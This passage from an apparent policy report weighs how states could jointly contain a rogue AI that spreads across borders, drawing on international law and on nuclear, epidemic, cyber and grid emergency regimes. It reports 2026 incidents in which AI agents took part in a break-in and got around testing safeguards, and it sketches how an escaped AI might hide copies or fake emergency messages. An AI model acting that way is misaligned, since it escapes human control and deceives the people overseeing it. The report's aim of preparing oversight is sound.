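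Three of the conditions would be hard to meet against a rogue AI. Courts read the "only way" condition so strictly that the plea has usually failed, and other lawful means rule it out even if they cost more. An opponent could argue that a threatened state should have used its right to disconnect itself under the ITU's constitution. The state could answer that disconnecting would not stop copies already inside its borders. Some scholars object that in a complex crisis no single measure is ever the only way, because governments need several at once. Lahmann thinks this objection matters less for cyber incidents because they usually have one identifiable source. But an AI on unknown machines in many countries has no single source, so the objection applies fully in situation (c).

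A state that contributed to the danger cannot plead necessity, and this rule could exclude the state best able to act. If the AI came from an American company and Washington had required no safeguards, other states could argue that the United States had helped cause the emergency. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts think that merely failing to prevent an attack does not bar the plea, but Lahmann would bar a state whose complete negligence helped cause the danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. If courts accepted that contested argument, a government that had done nothing would find the plea harder to use.

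A blameless victim state that lacks the skills to act might ask a stronger state for help. Lahmann doubts that the stronger state could invoke the victim's emergency as its own. The stronger state might lawfully supply the victim with the software, but this depends on whether necessity makes an act lawful or only excuses it, which lawyers have disputed for decades.

Finally, the limit on harm to others would rule out the broadest measures, such as a global internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, which would damage essential interests almost everywhere. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, which most lawyers take to include the ban on aggression. A missile strike on a foreign data center would need another justification, such as self-defense. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* notes that self-defense requires an armed attack and that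 most hostile cyber operations do not amount to one.

### Consent

Most of these disputes disappear if the host state consents. Under Article 20, valid consent makes an act lawful toward the state that gave it, as long as the act stays within the agreed limits. A government could set those limits long before an emergency. For example, it might let named foreign teams remove a particular AI from servers on its territory if its own officials had not answered a warning within an hour. It could exclude military systems and require a record of every machine the teams entered.

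One state's consent does not cover harm to others, so a team that shut down a shared server might still have to answer to another state whose hospitals depended on it. A government that hoped to profit from sheltering an AI would also be unlikely to consent in advance. But a government that mainly worried that a rival's request was a pretext might find it easier to agree in advance, when it could negotiate the conditions, than to judge a sudden request.

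## Comparison: standing mechanisms for joint emergency action in other fields

A standing mechanism is an arrangement, made before a crisis, that settles who warns, who decides and who acts. States have set up such mechanisms for other dangers that cross borders, including nuclear accidents, epidemics, natural disasters, asteroids and cyberattacks. Several have been tested in real emergencies, so there is evidence of how governments behave when an earlier agreement becomes inconvenient.

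### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations, 1986), a state must "forthwith" warn any country that an accident may affect if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and could endanger people across a border. The warning must cover the time, place and expected course of the accident, as far as the state knows them. Each party also keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Only three states had to consent for the treaty to take effect, which took a month. The Nuclear Energy Agency now counts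 136 parties. The state where the accident happens judges whether it meets the treaty's description, and nobody can order that state to shut down a reactor.

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) lets a state ask any other party for help. A party that is asked must promptly say whether it can help, but it may refuse. Parties tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could send. The requesting state stays in charge on its own territory. It also gives foreign teams immunity from prosecution and accepts liability for damage they cause there, unless it opted out of those terms.

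This is close to the advance consent that would let a foreign team remove a rogue AI from another country's servers. But like that consent, it would not protect the team from a third country's claims, because the liability rule covers only damage in the state that asked for help.

The main test of the IAEA's emergency response was the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. According to the IAEA (2011), its emergency center began work 56 minutes after the earthquake and reached Japan's contact point 39 minutes later. It sent its first message to member states 2 hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake. More than 200 trained staff then worked in shifts around the clock.

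The IAEA later reported that communication with Japan's contact point was difficult in the early phase. It improved after the agency's director general visited Tokyo a week into the crisis and the agency posted liaison officers there. Twenty-two states, including Iran and Israel, offered help. But Japan never invoked the Assistance Convention, and nobody used the IAEA's register of national teams. States sent help directly, and Japan had trouble accepting it at first because it had no national arrangements for doing so. Some governments gave their citizens in Japan safety advice that differed from Japan's, without explaining why.

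During the Fukushima nuclear accident, the worst since Chernobyl, Japan supplied its information under an article of the notification treaty that makes reporting optional, rather than under the treaty's binding duty to warn. This made little practical difference because Japan wanted to report. But a government that wanted to stay silent could decide for itself that the duty did not apply.

### Epidemics

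Chinese officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in its first months, and in 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations in response. A state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director general decides whether it is one, after hearing from the affected states and normally from a committee of experts. The director general then recommends measures, which, unlike the regulations, are not binding. A state that takes stricter measures than the WHO recommends is supposed to explain why, but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

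In January 2020 the World Health Organization's (WHO) emergency committee at first split over COVID-19, and the director general declared an emergency a week later. The WHO advised against travel restrictions, but most countries had closed their borders to some extent by the end of March. Some were probably right to, since early closures helped island states such as New Zealand keep the virus out for a long time. But ignoring shared advice makes coordination harder, even when the advice is mistaken.

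COVID-19 led to a second revision, which added a higher category, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely across countries. The changes took effect in September 2025 without giving the WHO any new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries. The United States rejected them (ASCP, *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules*, 2025), as did Italy. Two American cabinet members said the changes "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy" (9Colonne, *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*). A separate pandemic treaty is waiting for an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and the WHO (2026) announced in July 2026 that negotiations on it would continue.

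The revised rules had their first big test in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The WHO's director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on May 17 after consulting the two countries' health ministers. No director general had ever declared one before convening the Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). This is encouraging because one official could skip a slow step when waiting seemed dangerous. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out the recommendations that followed on May 22.

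States then did largely what they wanted. The WHO advised against closing borders, according to News On AIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a public health emergency* (2026), but Uganda closed its border with Congo, and Tedros asked it to reconsider. Other countries restricted travel with Uganda. Tedros called those restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting its cases openly, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), and Uganda called them unfair. In October Uganda, by then free of Ebola, barred travelers who had been in Congo from passing through. It did so because two people who had taken that route had tested positive in Nigeria and Kenya, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

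Uganda's complaint points to a problem for any warning system. If a government reports a danger honestly and its neighbors respond by cutting it off, the next government has a reason to keep quiet. That reason could be stronger with a rogue AI, because other states might close their network links within hours. A mechanism could weaken it by promising technical help to governments that report early and keeping agreed emergency lines open to them.

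The same warning led to very different results in the two countries. Uganda ended its outbreak in August after 20 confirmed cases. Congo had about 5,000 reported cases by August 18, and the true number may have been three or four times higher, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The count had doubled roughly every 23 days since Tedros declared the emergency, when there were more than 300 suspected cases. The committee found that basic measures such as tracing contacts were not reaching enough people, partly because of armed conflict. In late November the WHO (2026) was still calling for better security. Declaring an emergency does not give a weak state the means to carry out the recommended measures.

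### Satellites and asteroids

The European, French and Canadian space agencies founded the International Charter Space and Major Disasters in October 2000, acting on ideas from a United Nations conference the year before rather than responding to a particular disaster. A registered user, usually a national disaster agency, reports a flood, earthquake or oil spill to a single 24-hour access point. Space agencies then point satellites at the area, and specialists turn the images into maps, free of charge. Membership is voluntary, according to UN-SPIDER's *International Charter Space and Major Disasters*.

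Users activated the International Charter Space and Major Disasters 85 times in 52 countries in 2024, a record, according to the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*. The first useful information can take one to two days to arrive. After the Libyan floods of September 2023, EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency, listed Chinese, American, Japanese and European satellites among those that supplied images. Russia's emergency ministry helped analyze them, a year and a half after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Rivals could work together partly because nobody had to give up anything valuable. Each agency chose which images to share and kept control of its satellites.

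The asteroid mechanism is unusual because experts planned it before any modern disaster. The International Asteroid Warning Network collects observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to study how to deflect an asteroid. United Nations committees had worked on the idea for years before they recommended both bodies in February 2013. The same month, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured well over a thousand people, which probably helped publicize the existing plan.

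Both groups have numerical triggers. The network warns governments when an object larger than about 10 meters has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The planning group's trigger is the same chance of impact, but for an object larger than about 50 meters and an impact within 50 years. In late January 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed 1 percent, and the network issued its warning within days. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent in February and then fell almost to zero as astronomers refined the orbit. The planning group followed the case and waited for better data, which was sensible because the possible impact was seven years away.

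Observatories in many countries could look at the same object and calculate its path themselves, so no agency had to trust another's word. Neither group can make a state launch anything, and no government has had to decide whether to pay for a deflection mission in an emergency.

### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the only one of these fields whose emergency teams were created in response to a program that spread by itself. In November 1988 the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet, and within weeks the US government funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Another worm in 1989 showed that separate teams coordinated badly, and in 1990 the teams formed a worldwide association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It now has hundreds of member teams in about a hundred countries. They warn one another and exchange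 technical details, but none can order another to act.

The best example of joint action in this field is the response to Conficker, the worm that Egypt's shutdown later failed to silence. In 2009 a new version began looking for instructions under 50,000 new domain names a day, spread across more than a hundred national and general directories. A volunteer coalition of companies, researchers and internet administrators, working without a treaty, persuaded the registries in all those countries to block the names. This kept the worm's creators from controlling most of the infected machines. But the coalition could not clean other people's computers, and millions remained infected, so in this report's terms it achieved containment without eradication.

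When the WannaCry worm hit some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, a single researcher stopped most of its spread the same day by registering a web address that the worm's code checked. The researcher didn't know beforehand that this would work. The official networks mainly shared information afterward.

Governments have since built more formal arrangements. In 2024 the United Nations opened a voluntary directory of contact points, through which states can reach each other's diplomats and technical staff about a cyber incident. The European Union's cybersecurity reserve, created by a law that took effect in February 2025, pays private security firms in advance so that they can help members during a large incident. This eases a bottleneck, because much of the expertise is in companies. The reserve is too new to have much of a public record.

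### Undersea cables

Since the 1960s, telecom companies with undersea cables in the same region have shared the cost of repair ships, which wait in port with spare cable on board. When a cable breaks, its owner calls a ship, which normally has to be ready to sail within about a day. These are contracts between companies, so governments don't need to declare an emergency first.

Governments can still slow the repair of an undersea cable because repair ships often need permission to work in a country's waters. The Baltic repairs of November 2024 were quick, but in the Red Sea that year the ships had to deal with a war and a divided Yemen.

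### Who can order a shutdown

The mechanisms described so far all share warnings and offer help, but none can order a state to shut down its own infrastructure. The nuclear and health rules do bind states, but mostly to report. National governments still decide whether to close a reactor, a border or a network. A few arrangements elsewhere go further.

The United Nations Security Council has the broadest power. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order all members to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" with a state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the council banned nearly all trade with Iraq within four days. The threat need not come from a government. In 2014, the council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace. If a state sheltered a rogue AI, the council could order every neighbor to close its links to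 that state, so that the AI could not spread through one left open. But any of the five permanent members can veto an order. These include the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI compute, so the council could act against a small host state but not against either of them.

Europe's electricity grid has a mechanism closer to a joint shutdown. When demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls too far, relays in each country automatically disconnect some customers. The operators agreed on the thresholds beforehand, and EU law now requires them. On November 4, 2006, a German operator switched off a line over a river to let a ship pass, and the European grid broke into three parts. Relays in several countries cut off about 15 million households within seconds, without any government having to consent. French and Spanish customers lost power because of a mistake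 in Germany. Operators reconnected the three parts in 38 minutes, and nearly everyone had power again within two hours.

Automatic load shedding works partly because of self-interest. A grid operator that refused to disconnect anyone would risk losing its own grid, whereas a state that refuses to disconnect a rogue AI may hope that other states will accept the disruption instead. Each relay can also measure the grid's frequency independently, and a false alarm does limited harm because operators can restore power quickly. But no single measurement reveals a rogue AI, and restarting networks quickly could be dangerous if a copy remained hidden.

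After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, oil importers signed a treaty creating the International Energy Agency. If the group loses 7 percent of its oil supply, the treaty requires every member to cut consumption unless a large majority votes to stop the measures. Members have usually preferred to agree on joint releases from their oil reserves instead, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The voting rule is still worth copying because the measures go ahead even if members don't respond, but it would be dangerous for a measure as harmful as cutting off a country's internet.

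| Mechanism and origin | Trigger | Who judges | Who acts | Speed | Binding? | In a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions (Chernobyl) | Accident that may send radiation abroad | The state where it happens | That state warns; others may help | Hours | Duty to warn, but not to help | Fukushima: quick alert, assistance treaty unused |
| Health Regulations (SARS, COVID-19) | Outbreak that may spread abroad | WHO director general, normally with a committee | Each state | Days | Duty to report; advice is optional | Ebola 2026: quick declaration, ignored advice |
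| Space charter (UN conference) | Request from a registered user | The charter's duty staff | Space agencies | One to two days | No | 85 activations in 2024 |
| Asteroid groups (expert planning) | 1 percent chance of impact | Astronomers in many countries | Space agencies | Days | No | 2024 YR4: quick warning, risk then vanished |
| Response teams, UN directory (early worms) | Any serious incident | Each team or state | Teams and companies | Hours to days | No | Conficker contained, never eradicated |
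| EU cybersecurity reserve (growing cyber threats) | Request during a large incident | EU bodies | Private firms | Days | Firms act under contract | Little public record |
| Cable repair (routine breaks) | Broken cable | Its owner | Repair ships | About a day to sail | Contracts between companies | Baltic: under two weeks; Red Sea: months |
| European grid (shared frequency) | Falling frequency | Automatic relays | Grid operators | Seconds | Yes | 2006: 15 million households cut off, then restored |
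| Security Council (Second World War) | Threat to peace | 15 states, five with vetoes | All UN members | Days or longer | Yes | Iraq 1990: trade ban in four days |
| Oil sharing (1973 embargo) | 7 percent loss of supply | Agency staff, unless members overrule them | Member states | Weeks | Yes | Members prefer to agree case by case |

### What a mechanism for rogue AI could copy

Contact points are the easiest part to copy, and the players in RAND's exercise wanted them. Fukushima suggests that a contact list is not enough, since the IAEA contacted Japan in 95 minutes but got better information only after its own people were in Tokyo. States could therefore exchange liaison officers with one another's cybersecurity agencies before a crisis. A list for AI would also need to include the large cloud, chip and network companies, because they control most of the means of shutting systems down.

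An agreed severity scale would help governments decide when to call. The IAEA recommends classifying a nuclear emergency by conditions staff can observe at the plant, because computer models may not predict a radioactive release in time. Each class triggers steps officials chose in advance. For AI, an observable condition might be that a model's weights have left its operator's machines, or that a copy is running on hardware whose owner did not start it. Such conditions could trigger a warning and small, reversible steps, while people decide on larger measures.

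Ratings can also lag behind events. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident to the top of the seven-level international scale only on April 12, a month after the earthquake.

The IAEA also tests its emergency arrangements in regular exercises with member states, from checks of contact lists to full simulated emergencies. A 2013 exercise in Morocco simulated a deliberate attack with a dirty bomb. The published exercises on rogue AI have mostly involved officials from one country. A joint exercise could show whether Chinese and American contact points answer each other, and whether either side believes what the other tells it.

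Equipment placed in advance probably saves the most time. Cable owners pay for repair ships that are idle most of the year, because hiring one after a break would take too long. States could similarly pay for on-call response teams, independent radio links between emergency centers, and tools that search servers for a particular model. They would also need rules for letting foreign teams in, which Japan lacked in 2011. The cost would be small compared with even one day of a national internet shutdown.

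### Where the comparison fails

Most of these mechanisms are built for slower dangers. If copies of an AI doubled every day, as in the earlier illustration, their number would grow by about 7 percent in the 2 hours and 20 minutes that the IAEA took to send its first message in 2011. It would grow 32-fold in the five days between the Ebola declaration and the WHO's first formal recommendations. A warning system as fast as the IAEA's could be useful against such an AI, but a committee like the WHO's would be too slow to order containment.

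Unlike an earthquake or a virus, a rogue AI might interfere with emergency communications. In 2011 the IAEA communicated by telephone, fax, email and a password-protected website, and a capable AI might be able to read or block most of these. It might also impersonate a contact point to raise a false alarm in one country or tell another that the danger had passed. The IAEA already confirms that each message comes from an official contact point and that its meaning is clear. In an AI emergency, that check would need to work without the ordinary network, perhaps with codes that states had exchanged on paper and in person.

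A government can usually give orders to a nuclear plant or a public hospital, but the machines where a rogue AI runs may belong to companies in several countries. The cable owners and the Conficker coalition show that companies can organize quickly when they share an interest. But they had little reason to hide anything, whereas an AI company that reports an escape may face lawsuits, a fall in its share price and a shutdown order.

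Governments may also want to keep an AI's escape secret. Other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, but a copy of a stolen or military model might leave no trace that they could detect. The notification treaty does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognized nuclear powers have said that they would do so voluntarily. An agreement on AI would be easier for states to sign if it started with the same exemption for military systems, but it would then leave out some of the systems whose escape their owners would most want to hide.

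## The political record: has the need for joint action produced pressure for it?

States adopted conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl and rewrote the International Health Regulations after SARS, and a rogue AI might prompt similar agreements. If a government removed every copy on its territory and the AI kept coming back from abroad, that government and every other one watching would learn that national measures were not enough. On this argument, they would then have a strong reason to agree in advance on who warns, who decides and who acts.

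### From incapacity to cooperation

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known account of why states create international regimes, meaning shared rules and procedures for one area of their relations. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that governments often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain, because each deal takes effort to negotiate and no government can be sure what the others know or will do. A regime makes deals easier to negotiate and helps governments learn more about one another. It also gives them more reason to keep their promises, because the others will remember a broken promise in the next negotiation. No authority above the states has to enforce the rules.

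The difficulties of making agreements that Keohane described would be greatest in an AI emergency, when copies of the AI may multiply while officials are still working out whom to contact. If twenty governments arranged warnings and server access in pairs, they would need 190 agreements (20 × 19 / 2). With common rules, each government would sign one agreement, long before it had to act.

One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, members competed for oil and helped push up the price. When Iraq invaded Iran the next year, the agency did better at encouraging them to draw on their reserves. Having the agency didn't guarantee cooperation, but members could use it better the second time.

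Research on disasters helps explain when such arrangements come about. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political mood coincide, and that these "windows" soon close. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls the sudden, harmful events that open them "focusing events", and finds that their effect depends heavily on whether organized groups are ready to use them. The US Congress had argued about oil spill liability for some fourteen years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a law seventeen months after the spill.

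Keohane's theory therefore suggests what governments would want after an episode, and Kingdon's and Birkland's suggest when they might get it. None of the three shows that governments would succeed in creating an institution just because they need one. Many disasters have led to little more than speeches.

### How an episode could push states apart

Joseph Grieco, a critic of Keohane, argued in 1988 that states also care whether a rival gains more than they do. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, so a joint shutdown of all large data centers would cost the American economy more. Washington might therefore resist a shutdown even if it would make both countries safer.

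A government harmed by copies from abroad could also turn to national controls. It could build a network that works when cut off from the world, buy only chips it controls, or claim powers over foreign AI companies. These steps don't need other governments' consent, so they are quicker than a treaty. Uganda, for example, closed its border to keep out Ebola although the WHO had advised against it. National controls can also weaken later support for joint action, because a government that feels protected sees less to gain from helping others.

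Some governments would blame a rival. In RAND's exercise, players spent much of their effort on whether China was behind the attack. Even correctly identifying the source could divide states. If a model built in California damaged hospitals in Shanghai, Beijing might blame American negligence while Washington treated the damage as a shared emergency.

Others might decide that preparation is futile. That belief could be self-fulfilling, since a state has little reason to disconnect if it expects other states to stay connected.

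The argument also depends on an episode bad enough to convince governments but mild enough to leave them able to negotiate afterward. If nobody could remove the AI, governments would be convinced too late.

### What governments did after July 2026

By December 5, governments had had about four and a half months to respond to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

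| Step | Who took it | Nearest thing to a joint emergency measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch and safety bills, from July 23 | Members of the US Congress | None; the orders go to companies |
| Rejection of a kill switch, September 11 | UK government | None |
| Voluntary code, September | President Trump and American executives | None; no other state took part |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 21 | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Considering an international body that would help share information on incidents |
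| Paris Call, November 9 | Nine governments, several AI companies | Rapid alerts; "exploring" a cooperation mechanism |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | Presidents Trump and Xi | None reported |
| Bridgetown summit, November 23 | UN secretary-general, Barbados and others | A call for openness about incidents and near misses |
| Plan for a "Manchester Compact", November 30 | UK prime minister | Prompt incident reports |

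The American bills would add to what Washington can do by itself, as would the September agreement, to a limited extent. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (Agence France-Presse, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a group of American technology executives agreed with President Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Because the code is between a government and its own companies, it can't secure help from another state.

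The clearest counterexample is Britain, where the government treated its inability to act alone as a reason to reject a domestic power, not as a reason to seek joint action. Members of both houses of Parliament had proposed a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

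Some coverage made the government sound more fatalistic than it was. The headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) puts those words directly before the news that the government had rejected a kill switch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, said them, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). He was arguing that a British switch would do little against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if American companies built it.

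The Cabinet Office's reasoning works for a model that a foreign company runs abroad. It is much weaker for copies on British servers, because only Britain can lawfully order their removal unless it consents to foreign help. A joint shutdown consists of national shutdowns that happen at about the same time. If every government refused to create a national shutdown power because it would be insufficient alone, none could do its share of a joint shutdown.

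In October the British government proposed a clause that would extend national control abroad by letting it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays its access to some of them. The objection would be stronger in an emergency, when British defenders might need those models.

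### The declarations

Ten days after the British rejection, the offices of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had secured the backing of leaders of 21 countries for a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens by referring to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, which is direct evidence that heads of government knew of the summer's incidents. The leaders asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds that the body would define common standards and encourage states to share information about incidents. The United States and China did not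 sign, and France, Britain and Japan did not sign at first.

Those three joined the Paris Call in November. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, six governments and ten companies signed at first, and the list stayed open. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

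The signatories accept that joint action is needed, writing that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". They call rapid alert systems essential for "collective responses to emerging threats", and want governments and companies to classify incidents in the same way and promptly share information about serious ones. These include "AI control incidents", so the alerts would cover an escaping AI as well as criminal misuse.

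Their promises on stopping an AI are much weaker. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That covers situation (a), where one willing operator runs every copy, but not copies that have escaped. On joint action, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration doesn't require anyone to disconnect anything at another state's request, or set a date for deciding whether it should. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is fair, though a common classification of incidents would be useful even without further agreement.

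The United States and China, the two states that matter most, met separately. By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the time, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

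The agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is about AI that governments operate, and a promise to keep humans in charge of one's own weapons has little bearing on a rogue system that nobody controls. It might still help indirectly, since two governments that trust each other's control of military AI would be a little less likely to mistake a rogue system for an attack by the other.

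On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that states should develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing regime. His successor, whom states had not yet chosen, will take on the task. Agence France-Presse called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

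Guterres also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Summit participants wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries. The summit's Call to Action is mainly about investment in those countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, which could give a rogue AI more places to run unless the investment paid for security too. It could also pay to train security teams, which these countries need because containing a rogue AI depends on the least protected country.

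The next day Guterres addressed the Security Council, the one body that could order states to cut their communications with another. In Xinhua's long article on the speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he singled out the dangers of AI on the battlefield, AI-made falsehoods and an uncontrolled race between companies and states. The article does not list a spreading AI among these dangers or include any call for joint emergency measures.

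On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles for a G20 agreement, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. One principle is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Another is that developers report incidents quickly. The announcement includes no plan for several governments to step in together. The forum is more promising than the content so far, because the United States and China both belong to the G20.

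### Proposals for acting together

Proposals from outside government go further. In September, experts from the United States and China put forward ideas developed in unofficial talks. Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jiang was concerned about speed, since one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Jiang also proposed that both governments bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, protect energy, finance and healthcare, and agree on what "meaningful human control" means.

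A rogue AI could set off this kind of exchange, so the hotline would be useful even though Jiang designed it for military systems. But it would help only if someone answered, and in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. In Washington, responsibility for AI security is divided among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so a Chinese official with an urgent warning might not know which of them to call.

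Scientists have proposed broader arrangements. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for agreements on emergency preparedness. National AI safety authorities would meet to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response. This is close to a standing mechanism, but the researchers didn't specify who would order a shutdown. Governments have adopted incident reporting, at least in words, but mostly not the contingency plans. The Paris Call includes no joint exercises, which would probably be the cheapest way to test whether any such plan works.

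The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start by arguing that no country could halt development alone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the pause might hold for a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

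The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it. The council would be small so that its members could change the rules quickly. Coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

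The limit of 16 chips was meant to stop secret training, but it would also help against a spreading AI. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for one copy of a trillion-weight model. An unmonitored site could therefore host one copy of a large model, or many copies of a small one. Most sites that could run many copies of a large model would be on a list. That would turn much of situation (c), where nobody knows which machines the AI is using, into situation (b).

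The draft's emergency provisions allow "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was about to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy them, even in a state outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder steps such as sanctions. The provisions are aimed at governments and companies that break the ban. They would give members some legal cover for entering foreign machines, but they contain no procedure for switching off copies of a rogue AI in many countries at once. They could also frighten states that stayed outside the agreement, since one member's judgment of the evidence might be enough for an attack.

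Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and list its drawbacks, including the loss of America's technological lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They want the text to be ready when world leaders decide to act, which matches Kingdon's advice about policy windows. If a spreading AI opens the window, though, negotiators will need a different text from one that limits training.

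### What surveys have asked

Pollsters do not seem to have asked the public whether an international body should be able to order an AI shutdown. The closest polls cover the danger of AI and the speed of its development. In one, half of American adults wanted a pause. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

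*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts on practices that included an emergency plan, which could involve switching systems off. But the plan would belong to a company, and the survey didn't ask whether one state should be able to stop a model in another.

Signatures are weaker evidence, because only supporters sign. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In September 2026, more than 70 British lawmakers asked Burnham to support a ban, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

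Someone who wants a pause in AI development might still refuse to let foreign officials disconnect a local data center. A useful survey would state what people would have to give up. Researchers could ask people in several countries whether they would accept a day without the internet if other governments requested it, and whether their answer would change if the request came from Washington or Beijing.

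### Whether the months since July are a fair test

As far as the published texts show, no state has agreed to a joint emergency measure since July. This is weaker evidence against the need for joint action than it seems. No state had to step in to end the incidents of 2026, so they did not show that a state acting alone would fail. A government could reasonably conclude from them that companies need better monitors and quicker reporting.

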